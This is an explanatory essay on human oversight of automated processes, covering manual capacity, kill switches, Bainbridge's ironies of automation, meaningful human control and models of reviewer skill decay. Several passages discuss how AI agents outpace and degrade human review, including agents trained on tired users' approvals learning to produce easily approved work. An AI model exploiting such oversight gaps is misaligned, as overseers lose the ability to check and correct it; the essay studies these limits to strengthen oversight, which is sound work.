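# Human override and error detection when automated processes exceed manual capacity

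## Two kinds of delegation: work people could still do, and work they could not

Human oversight of automation means keeping people able to watch an automated process, correct its errors, stop it, or take back its work. Banks, stock exchanges, power companies and air traffic services run much of their daily work through software and commonly keep staff on hand in case it fails. If it fails, their options depend first on whether they could still do the work by hand.

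People could still process loan applications without software. A clerk reads the applicant's income, debts and payment history, then approves or refuses the loan. Software now makes many of these decisions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, includes credit approvals among its examples. If the software went down for a week, clerks who knew the lending rules could take over, though applicants would wait longer.

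No staff of clerks could have done the work of the order router at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, even on a normal day. An order router is a program that breaks customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to the exchanges that can fill them. Knight's router carried one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. When it malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, it made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an enforcement order of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

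*Manual capacity* means the amount, speed and difficulty of work that the available staff can handle without the automated system. A *task within manual capacity* is an automated task that trained people could still do by hand at an acceptable rate and quality. A *task beyond manual capacity* is one that people could not take over, because of its speed, its volume, the number of variables in it or the difficulty of judging the result. Because manual capacity depends on the available staff, it differs between organisations and changes over time. A bank that dismissed its loan clerks five years ago may have no manual capacity for loan review, even if people elsewhere could do it easily. Staff may also be able to handle only part of a task. When the UK's automatic flight-plan system failed in August 2023, for example, staff entered plans by hand and kept some of the traffic moving.

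### Speed, volume, variables and judgement

People easily confuse speed with volume, since a fast process usually has a large volume too. A little arithmetic separates them. Suppose cases arrive at a rate of *a* per minute, one person needs *t* minutes for each, and every decision has to come within *d* minutes. To keep up with the volume, an organisation needs at least *a* × *t* people. To meet the deadline, it needs *t* to be no longer than *d*, and the number of people does not appear in that condition at all. If a clerk could check one of Knight's trades in ten seconds, about 15,000 clerks could have matched the router's volume, and each of them would still have finished ten seconds after the trade. So more staff can in principle cure an excess of volume but not an excess of speed. (Several people can sometimes split one case and shorten *t*, but only if the case splits.)

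Many European banks complied with EU asset freezes by screening the payer and the payee in every transfer. This flagged a very large number of payments, most of them wrongly. The law firm HFW's *SEPA and Instant Payments Sanctions Compliance* notes that telling a false match from a real one takes time and human interaction, but an instant transfer has to settle within ten seconds. Banks could not verify flagged payments in that time, so they rejected them, according to recital 25 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024). Hiring more checkers would not have helped, because each check still took too long. The regulation instead requires banks to compare their customers with the asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and they no longer screen each instant transfer for that purpose, so people can judge doubtful matches without the ten-second limit. This requirement took effect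 on 9 January 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*.

In 1968, Wall Street's clerks still processed share trades largely by hand and could not keep up with the volume. Time's *Wall Street* (1968) reported that the New York Stock Exchange averaged nearly 13 million shares a day early that year, almost double the 1965 rate. Brokers began to lose track of transactions, according to the SEC Historical Society. The backlog hid theft as well as errors, and the society's *Transformation & Regulation* cites one estimate that thieves took $100 million to $400 million from investors between 1964 and 1969. More than 160 brokerage firms disappeared, about half of them through mergers, according to Financial History (2025). Extra clerks would have helped, but recruits needed training and supervision, and experienced managers at some firms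 "had not groomed successors", according to an exchange report quoted in DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*.

The exchanges tried to cut the inflow of trades by closing at 2 p.m. for six weeks. Average daily volume in New York fell by 24.5 percent, though Time's *Wall Street Speeding It Up* (1968) attributed part of the drop to nervous investors. That summer the exchanges closed on Wednesdays. New York traded a record 21.35 million shares the day after the first Wednesday closure, according to Time's *Wall Street* column, so at least some of the demand may only have shifted by a day.

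*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on human review of AI output, recommends the same kind of remedy. It argues that review becomes nominal once volume persistently exceeds capacity, so the organisation should keep the inflow below what reviewers can handle. The paper also notes that a person or an AI must then choose what gets in. Human gatekeepers use up the review time that the limit should protect, and AI gatekeepers can make the same errors that the review exists to catch. The exchanges avoided this choice in 1968 because a closing time requires no judgement about any particular trade.

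Some work is beyond people because it involves too many variables that depend on each other. For example, a program might set the output of hundreds of power stations so that no line overloads, where the right setting for each station depends on the others. Dividing the stations among ten engineers would not solve the problem, because each would need to know what the other nine were doing. In *Ironies of Automation*, a classic paper on the operators of automated plants, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time when it makes them faster and takes more dimensions into account than the person can. Engineers might manage a grid by hand if they simplified the problem by leaving wide safety margins and adjusting only a few stations, but the electricity would cost more.

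Some results are hard to judge even with plenty of time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent, an AI program that writes and changes software on its own. They felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of generating evidence that would diagnose a fault. A second reviewer running the same checks would probably miss the same defects. The remedy is better evidence, such as a test aimed at a specific fault or a second method of reaching the answer.

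A task can be impossible for people on one of these counts and easy on another. Knight's router was far too fast for people, but its error was easy to detect. It made 4 million trades in response to 212 customer orders. Comparing the orders received with the trades made would have exposed the fault, but Knight had no control that did this.

### Override, take-over, stopping and falling back

"Human control" covers at least four separate abilities.

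| Term | What people do | State of the automated system |
|---|---|---|
| Override | Replace or cancel one particular decision | Keeps running |
| Take-over | Assume the whole task while the work still has to go on | Gives up the task |
| Stop control, often "kill switch" | Halt the process without doing its work instead | Stops, and the work stops with it |
| Manual fallback | Do some or all of the work by hand, according to a plan | Unavailable |

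A person may have one of these without the others. A loan officer may have authority to reverse a refusal but no way to turn off the scoring program. A pilot can take over from the autopilot but cannot stop the flight. Bainbridge gives an aircraft in the air as an example of a process that cannot be shut down, so someone or something must stabilise it.

Trading firms are often in the opposite position. European rules, in a chapter on the *Resilience of Trading Systems*, require an investment firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue to which it connects. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's markets regulator ESMA, describes it as an emergency measure. A person can use it without being able to trade in the algorithm's place. Trades that have already gone through stay on the firm's books, and getting rid of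 them takes separate work and skill.

A manual fallback needs more than a written procedure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) sets an unusually explicit test for cases where a single design defect disables every copy of a reactor's digital safety system at once. A plant may count an operator's action as the backup only if the plant has validated the action as feasible and reliable and the operator can finish in time to limit the event. The displays and controls must also be unlikely to share the defect, so the manual controls should connect downstream of the equipment that the defect can affect. According to GlobalSpec's summary, a US nuclear standard on manual actions sets out how to determine whether an operator may perform a given safety action or whether the plant needs automatic protection or a redesign. These decisions depend on comparing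 the time available with the time required, and both are uncertain. When the NRC circulated draft guidance on crediting manual actions, commenters asked for more help with that uncertainty.

### How work leaves manual capacity

A task that starts within manual capacity can later exceed it. For example, a bank automates loan review, finds that each decision costs almost nothing, and accepts ten times as many applications. It lets some of the clerks go, and the rest handle so few files themselves that they lose their ability through lack of practice, which is called *skill decay*. Meanwhile, car dealers and property websites start to promise customers an answer in minutes. After a few years, returning to week-long manual review would break the businesses that had come to depend on fast decisions, even if the bank could staff it. The flagged payments in Europe came to exceed manual capacity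 in this last way, because the transfers around them had become faster even though the checkers had become no slower.

An organisation's manual capacity can also limit how fast it can work with partners that have automated their work. According to DTCC, some brokers had automated their back offices before 1968, but problems at other firms still held them up.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses three terms for AI research that are also useful here. *Oversight demand* is how much oversight a process needs. *Oversight capacity* is the ability to provide it, including through expertise, labour and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the demand and the oversight that people actually achieve. They may achieve less than their capacity allows if an organisation decides that checking costs too much. Automation can widen the gap, but it can also narrow it, because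 better tools raise capacity.

It is hard to tell from a system's accuracy how much human review it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed 39.2 percent human review, about a third more than the other, which needed 29.6 percent. Organisations can also deliberately keep automated work small enough for people to handle. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68 percent of which ran for at most ten steps before human intervention.

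A task can outgrow what people could do manually without causing an immediate failure. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which AI agents act faster and in greater numbers than their overseers can follow. Counting the reviewers would not reveal this state, and the paper warns that it can exist long before any specific failure gets past the overseers.

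### Four questions, and the evidence on them

Whether people could still do a task manually affects whether they notice errors, whether their skills last, how the operation recovers, and what oversight can achieve.

The basic measure for errors is *unaided detection*, the share of errors that people find without the automated checker they normally use. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, separate three problems that can look alike. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's wrong advice or to miss what it fails to flag. The *out-of-the-loop problem* is slower and poorer intervention by people who have been watching a process rather than running it. *Skill decay* is the loss of the skill itself. A reviewer who defers to the system may still be competent, and someone who has lost track of the process may need only time to catch up,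 but someone who has lost the skill needs practice. A single test with the automated aid switched on cannot show whether people are losing the ability to work without it.

The skills people need to keep depend on whether they could do the task themselves. Loan clerks need to remain able to review loans. Nobody at a brokerage could ever route 1,500 orders a second, so staff there need to remain able to notice that something is wrong, stop it and find the cause. Recovery also differs. Clerks can go back to paper and clear the backlog later, while a firm with a broken router has to repair it or use another, and sort out whatever the broken one did in the meantime.

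Oversight has two common forms. With a *human in the loop*, a person approves each decision before it takes effect. With a *human on the loop*, a person watches and intervenes only when needed. Some processes are too fast for a person to approve each decision. In either form, *meaningful human oversight* requires that people have the information, ability, authority, time and incentive to change the outcome. The EDPS paper contrasts it with a procedural formality and cites the UK's 2020 exam-grading algorithm, where an external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding things that effective oversight might do: take over when the system fails, detect its errors, or combine with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An arrangement can achieve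 only one of these.

The evidence comes from very different kinds of sources. Theory explains why supervision might fail, and formal models show what follows from stated assumptions, though their numbers are usually illustrative rather than measured. Experiments can isolate a cause, but they typically last hours and include more errors than a real workplace would see. Field studies follow real workers for longer, but their causes are harder to separate. Gan and Gan note that evidence of weaker unaided performance in medicine and aviation does not isolate the mechanism. Incident reports give the most detail on what people saw and did, but only for failures serious enough for somebody to investigate. Their findings also need some care, since companies may not have admitted them. Knight, for example, settled without admitting or denying most of the SEC's findings. Rules establish what organisations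 must have in place. Surveys are better evidence of what organisations actually have, but respondents describe their own arrangements and can report a fallback as sound when nobody has ever tried it.

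## The theoretical case: why supervising a machine is harder than doing the work

When a company automates a plant, it usually keeps some people in the control room to watch and step in if something goes wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that this job is in important respects harder than their old one, even though it looks easier. She wrote mainly about process plants, where machines keep temperatures, pressures and flows on target. She observed that designers of such plants may regard the operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation. The operator is then left with the tasks the designers could not think how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

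Her paper explains why people who could once do the work become worse at taking it over again. A separate, shorter argument, in a few paragraphs on monitoring, explains why nobody can check certain machine decisions, however much practice they have had.

### How a capable operator loses the ability to take over

Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. Someone who ran a plant for ten years and then watched a computer run it for five may therefore handle it like a beginner. An experienced operator raising the temperature of a tank by hand makes a few adjustments and brings it smoothly to the new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and sends it swinging around the target. Out-of-practice operators also have to wait to see the effect of each adjustment. If the temperature does something odd, they cannot easily tell whether the plant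 is faulty or they misjudged the last adjustment. They usually take over because something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would on an ordinary day.

To handle an unfamiliar fault, an operator also needs to understand how the process behaves. According to Bainbridge, people build this understanding only by using it and seeing whether it worked, and they recall it efficiently only if they use it often. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the supervisors of her day were former manual operators "riding on their skills", and that later generations would not have those skills. If so, a plant's good record in its first years of automation is weak evidence that its operators will be able to take over manually twenty years later.

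Even a fully skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. By the time they took the controls, they had worked out what was likely to happen next and what they might do about it. The out-of-the-loop problem is that a supervisor responding to a sudden alarm has no time to prepare this way and has to act on very little information.

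Bainbridge, citing Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

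Automation can also hide a fault while it grows. If a cooling pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens a valve a little further each hour, and the temperature reading stays normal. Once the valve is fully open, the temperature starts to climb, and the operator takes over a plant with no spare cooling. Someone working the valve by hand would probably have noticed that they had to keep opening it. For this reason, Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual control movements as well as wrong readings, and to fail obviously rather than gradually.

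All of this concerns work within manual capacity. The operator could do the job with enough practice and enough warning, and automation takes both away. (The hidden fault is a partial exception, because a controller can also mask trouble in work that nobody could do by hand.)

### Decisions that no operator can check

The second argument is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is working. The system's decisions are too fast and weigh too many factors for anyone to follow in real time, so the operator can only judge at a more general level whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if the company uses a computer because human judgement is not adequate for the task, human judgement is a poor guide to which of the computer's decisions to accept, and she concluded that the human monitor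 "has been given an impossible task."

A program that sets the output of hundreds of power stations might turn down a cheap station and turn up an expensive one. This looks like a mistake to the engineer on duty, and it may be one, but it may also be preventing an overload on a line 300 kilometres away. If she overrides the program whenever its choices look odd, she cancels the decisions the company bought it to make, but if she accepts every odd choice, she is not checking its work. Practice running a simpler grid by hand would not help her decide, even if she had done it the day before.

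Her argument is that people are too slow to check the program's decisions and also judge such cases badly. Extra time removes only the first obstacle. An engineer who spent a week reworking one decision could find out whether the program followed its rules, but might still be unable to tell whether the decision was a good one.

### Which remedies suit which kind of work

To counter the loss of skill, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if managers rejected that. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so operators also need general strategies for solving problems. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the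 least practice during their daily work.

These measures preserve manual capacity, so they help people take over only where people can still do the work by hand. Elsewhere, they can still keep people in practice at stopping the process and diagnosing problems.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's reasoning to remedies such as training and procedures. These rest on somebody's picture of the work, and real work always differs from that picture. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its manufacturer insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training, and the pilots did not know about software that could push the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed. Hollnagel and Dekker think most systems keep working because people can improvise, and that training that teaches only compliance can weaken this ability. Bainbridge had made a similar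 point when she called it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Alarms can help with both kinds of work if someone can specify in advance what counts as abnormal, but many red lights flashing at once confuse people. Displays can also show operators the correct range for each reading. However, a computer that can calculate the range can also check the reading against it, and operators will not keep watching a display that is almost never wrong.

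Another remedy is to change the machine. If people must follow its decisions in detail, it has to make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even when that is technically less efficient. This can allow people to check the task again, but the company gives up some of the speed or quality it automated for and may not gain much in return. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload.

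The last group of remedies depends on how long people have before a failure does damage, and does not require them to understand the machine's decisions or be able to run the process themselves. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the plant should shut itself down. If it is safe to spend several minutes working out what is happening, a person can shut it down instead. When failures develop within seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded, nobody should build the process. For slightly slower failures, operators can sometimes gain time with a response they have rehearsed until they can do it without thinking.

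### When checking is easier than doing

People can often check an answer that they could not have produced, which weakens the "impossible task" argument. For example, someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,051, but only one multiplication to check the answer, 83 × 97.

Double-entry bookkeeping offers a similar check. It records every transaction as both a debit and an equal credit, so the two totals must match. An accountant who could never process a million payments by hand can still see that the totals differ by €40. Likewise, European power grids run at 50 hertz, and the frequency drops when customers draw more power than the stations supply and rises when they draw less. An engineer can detect an imbalance from that one number without being able to work out the settings for hundreds of stations.

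In these cases the person checks the result and does not need to know how the computer reached it. Bainbridge recommended much the same for computers that catch human mistakes. She wrote that, except where a specific sequence matters, it is better to check the effects of people's actions, because such a check assumes nothing about their strategy. The same reasoning applies when a person checks a computer.

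However, such a check finds only errors that change the number being monitored. If a bank credits €900 to the wrong customer, its books still balance. A grid at exactly 50 hertz may still have an overloaded line or cost twice what it should to run. The number is also less informative when the automation is working to hold it steady. Automatic controls can keep the frequency near 50 hertz by drawing on reserve power, and the reading will look normal until the reserve runs out. An engineer who wants early warning has to watch the reserve too.

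The reading must also come from a source that the fault cannot affect, and arrive in time for people to act. A daily reconciliation will find a duplicate payment, but perhaps only after the recipient has spent the money.

Some work has no such number. When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer. People then rely on signs that are easy to see, a poor check that can be worse than none if it makes them confident. They take a fluent style or citations as evidence of accuracy, and experienced programmers assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

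People who cannot do the work may still be able to detect errors in it, but only errors that have a visible and timely effect on something they know how to read. Where this kind of checking works best, a computer can usually make the comparison too, and the person decides what to do about the result. A total that is wrong by €40 gives someone a reason to stop the process and investigate, but it does not identify the faulty payment, so it gives no basis for overriding any particular decision.

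### Whether a stop button is enough

A supervisor at a trading firm might see the firm's losses, its holdings and the number of orders going out. She might be able to cancel every order at once, but not to tell whether any single order is sensible. Whether she has "meaningful human control" depends on how the term is defined. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and find that it still has no universally accepted definition.

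The best-known philosophical account also comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that a person can be "in the loop" without being in control, for instance if the job is to press a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. The paper sets two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a theory of when people are responsible for their actions.

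The first is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, in changed circumstances as well as familiar ones. They describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

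The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

For the trading supervisor, tracking depends mostly on how the firm designed the program. If it keeps sending orders after losses exceed what the managers would accept, it is not responding to their reasons. Her button corrects this for the process as a whole, but not for a single bad order. Tracing is easier for her to satisfy, because she must understand the program's capabilities and limits but need not be able to reproduce its decisions. A designer or manager could also meet this condition in her place. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can be meaningful at a distance, and that engineers can improve it by changing the surroundings, for example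 by giving driverless cars their own lanes.

Tracing can fail even when everyone involved is competent. In one of their examples, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that the commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders do, but they overestimate the weapon, so nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The same could happen at the trading firm if the programmers expect the supervisor to catch a fault that she believes they have ruled out. Her sense of responsibility may also depend on how much choice she has. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one.

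Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for, which they take to be reducing risk. A person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four things are true:

- *Causal power*: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: she knows enough about the situation, including what her interventions would do.
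- *Self-control*: she can decide on an action and carry it out, which excessive boredom or exhaustion may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: she wants to reduce the risk.

The knowledge does not have to be complete. Someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker can hit the stop button without knowing anything about its software. On this account, the trading supervisor may be effective against a runaway loss, which she can see and halt, but useless against orders that are each slightly overpriced, because she cannot recognise them.

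Even against runaway losses, her position may be weaker than it looks. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference, such as a broken stop button. They also warn that a person may be unable to use an option available for only a split second. Her intention to oversee well can weaken if she has conflicting roles, such as when her bonus depends on trading volume, or if she must justify every intervention in writing and expects to have no good explanation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that designers cannot stop someone with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but could make good intentions more likely by making the work motivating and satisfying.

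### Oversight that protects the system instead of the public

Ineffective supervision can itself do harm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and argued that, according to most research, people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies describe. The policies create false confidence that a flawed algorithm is safe to use, and they shift blame from the agency heads and vendors who chose it to the front-line staff who operate it.

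One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replied that a score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change the outcome, and that if it does change the outcome, it needs to be good enough to deserve that influence. If officials trust an algorithm only when people override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

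Much of Green's evidence comes from decisions that people could make themselves, such as whether to release a defendant before trial. Oversight presumably works less well where people could not do the work, unless they have an easy check of the kind described above. But his definition of oversight covers human judgement on individual decisions as they are made, so a button that halts a whole process falls largely outside his evidence. His objection would apply fully to a rule that treated the trading supervisor as protection against bad individual orders. A rule that treated her only as a limit on total losses would be more defensible, if the firm could show that supervisors press the button in time. Green wants government agencies to provide this kind of evidence before they adopt an algorithm, along with a written justification for using it, and to submit both for public review and approval.

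In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes failures in which a human operator with limited control takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Her first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing the plant had too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began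 and designers had left vital readings off the panel.

The accident also illustrates how an easy check fails. The operators were reading one number in place of another, and because of the fault, the first no longer indicated the second. They had ample power to intervene, but without the right information, their interventions did damage. The trading supervisor risks similar blame. After a large loss, investigators can easily establish that she had a button and did not press it, but it is harder to establish what her screen gave her reason to believe at the time.

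### Recent replies

Gaube and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Citing both Green and Elish, they write that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They propose spreading the work over several layers. Real-time overseers correct or halt individual outputs. In the systemic layer, overseers study results over days or weeks and change the system itself, for instance by retraining it. In the compliance layer, they enforce rules and contracts.

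This arrangement suits a supervisor who can stop a process but not judge its decisions, because someone else can judge them more slowly. Analysts at the trading firm could compare a week of orders with market prices, find that the program consistently overpays, and have it changed. The pattern may be visible even when no single order looks wrong, but the firm would overpay for a week before the analysts found it.

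Layers of oversight also create new gaps. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, they found a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the problem to the other. They concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which might need built-in restrictions before deployment. They leave open what should happen where meaningful oversight is not achievable.

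Mitchell and colleagues focus on keeping the overseer capable. They discuss AI agents that carry out long tasks and repeatedly stop to ask the user's permission. These agents produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it, and users who approve one request after another stop paying attention. Extended use also weakens the skills that reviewing requires, so "oversight degrades the overseer", as they put it. Their position paper draws on other people's studies, and some of the evidence is preliminary. But it adds a mechanism that was not in Bainbridge's account. If developers train the next version of an agent on users' approvals, tired users teach it to produce work that is easy to approve.

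They also argue that people may not adapt to agents as readily as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a plan is already under way. They add that AI trained on human preferences inherits the weaknesses of the people who give them, so they don't expect better alignment to make oversight unnecessary.

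Many of their proposals are for people who could judge the work if they were alert and in practice. They suggest that users record their own view before seeing the agent's, review related actions as a batch, and regularly do the task without AI. Like hands-on control in each shift, these measures do little for someone who could never have judged the decisions. Breaks, and a rule that overseers must not profit from approving the output, would help the trading supervisor as well.

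Another of their suggestions might also help: planting known errors in the output to see whether the supervisor catches them. The firm could simulate a runaway loss and time how long she takes to stop it. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it, so the firm would do better to run such tests as drills away from the live system. Even then, a good result would show only that the supervisor recognises the kinds of failure the firm thought to include.

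## Models of detection, skill reserves and backlogs

Bainbridge explained why people lose skill under automation, but not how much skill an organisation should hold in reserve. Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of that reserve for people who check work with an automated checker. In their example, a team of engineers reviews software changes after an analysis tool has scanned them. When the tool fails, the engineers have to find the errors without it.

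The model covers reviewers' skill at telling bad work from good, but not their throughput, the number of items they can review in an hour. Even excellent reviewers can fall far behind, so an organisation also needs a separate, simpler calculation of its backlog.

### How to measure detection

A reviewer can miss an error, or she can flag an item that has nothing wrong with it. Her *hit rate* is the share of errors that she flags, and her *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that she flags. The hit rate alone is misleading, because a reviewer who flagged everything would score 100 percent. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into one measure of how well she tells errors from sound items:

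d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A reviewer who catches half the errors and flags 5 percent of the sound items has a d' of 1.645. A reviewer who flags items at random flags errors and sound items at the same rate, so her d' is zero.

In signal detection theory, each item seems wrong to the reviewer to some degree, and she flags the items above a threshold. Errors seem more wrong on average than correct items, but the two groups overlap. If she lowers her threshold, she catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. Her d' stays the same, because it measures how well she can tell the two groups apart.

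If a person and a checker have independent evidence, and the person combines it as well as possible, it adds up in units of d' squared. Suppose the reviewer above works with a checker whose own d' is 2.5. The squares are 2.71 and 6.25, which add up to 8.96, and the square root of that is 2.99. With the false-alarm rate still at 5 percent, the pair detects 91.1 percent of errors. (The squares add for the same reason that averaging four independent measurements halves the random error: four equally good sources of evidence double d'.)

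Gan and Gan split the reviewer's 2.71 into a baseline of 0.25, which people untrained in the task could supply, and 2.46 of task-specific skill.

### Why a better checker lowers the return on skill

Evidence usually has diminishing returns. If the reviewer's skill increased from 2.46 to 3.46, her detection without a checker would rise from 50 to about 61 percent. The same gain would raise detection from 91.1 to about 93.5 percent with the checker just described, and from 99.6 to 99.7 percent with a checker whose d' is 4. The extra skill costs the same in each case, so an organisation with a very good checker has little reason to pay for it on an ordinary day.

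Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. In each one, people lose 15 percent of their skill every period. The organisation can restore it by training them or by leaving them some of the routine work, which is slower than automating it. The checker is out of action a fifth of the time, usually for several periods in a row. Each organisation chooses the policy that minimises its long-run losses, including all the harm from missed errors. The results below come from a model with illustrative parameters, and nobody has measured them in a real organisation.

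| Checker | Skill kept | Detection with checker | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

Going from the worst checker to the best raises detection from 86.8 to 99.3 percent while the checker works, but lowers it from 75.0 to 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. People with no task-specific training would detect 12.6 percent. The organisation with the best checker does no routine practice and only a little training. It starts rebuilding its skills as soon as the checker fails, so most of the difference disappears within ten periods.

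The managers in this model foresee the loss of skill and bear the consequences of every missed error, so they are not letting the skill go out of complacency, and on average they are right to do so. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the one with the worst, even though it misses far more during interruptions (41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent). The checker fails a fifth of the time in this model. If it failed less often, the managers would have even less reason to keep people in practice.

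An organisation might prefer to judge itself by a minimum standard rather than its average, especially if one missed error during an outage could be catastrophic. It could, for example, require the ability to detect at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails. In the simulation, this requirement adds about 15 percent to the cost with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones, because those organisations already hold enough skill. Organisations that bear only part of the harm hold even less skill. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker fails, rather than 50 percent.

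The argument depends on diminishing returns, which do not always hold. If an organisation tolerates very few false alarms, a reviewer needs strong evidence to flag anything, and a little skill detects almost no errors until a checker adds to it. In the model, this exception occurs only when the limit on false alarms is below about 2.3 percent and the people and the checker together detect fewer than half of the errors.

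### Whether the evidence really adds up

The simulation also assumes that people use the checker's evidence fully. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested this in three experiments with 113 people. Participants judged whether random-dot images were mostly blue or mostly orange, with or without an aid they knew was right 93 percent of the time. The aid raised their d' by about 0.5. Full use of its evidence, calculated by adding the squares of the two d' values, would have raised it by about 1.5, so they got roughly a third of the possible benefit. They would probably have done better by copying the aid. Neither showing them the aid's confidence nor awarding points for correct answers helped.

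*Leaving money on the table* (2025), a later experiment with 127 people, found that performance fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. If reviewers at work also underuse their checkers, their own skill matters more on ordinary days than Gan and Gan assume, and employers have more reason to maintain it.

Another problem is that a reviewer and a checker that both rely on the same faulty manual will make the same mistakes. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models evidence as a set of cues, some of which the person and the AI share. Suppose that a reviewer has ten equally useful cues and the AI has five, four of which she already has. If she counts each cue once, she has eleven. If she treats the AI's advice as wholly new, she counts four cues twice, and her accuracy falls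 to what she would get from about 9.8 cues, which is worse than using her own ten without the AI. In the model, making a weak AI more capable can make her less accurate if she trusts it fully and shares more than half of its cues.

Distrust can partly protect her from this, but it also wastes good advice. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with one of two AI models from 2024. Help from the AI raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though they gave its evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger model, would have done better alone.

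### The reserve has to last until help arrives

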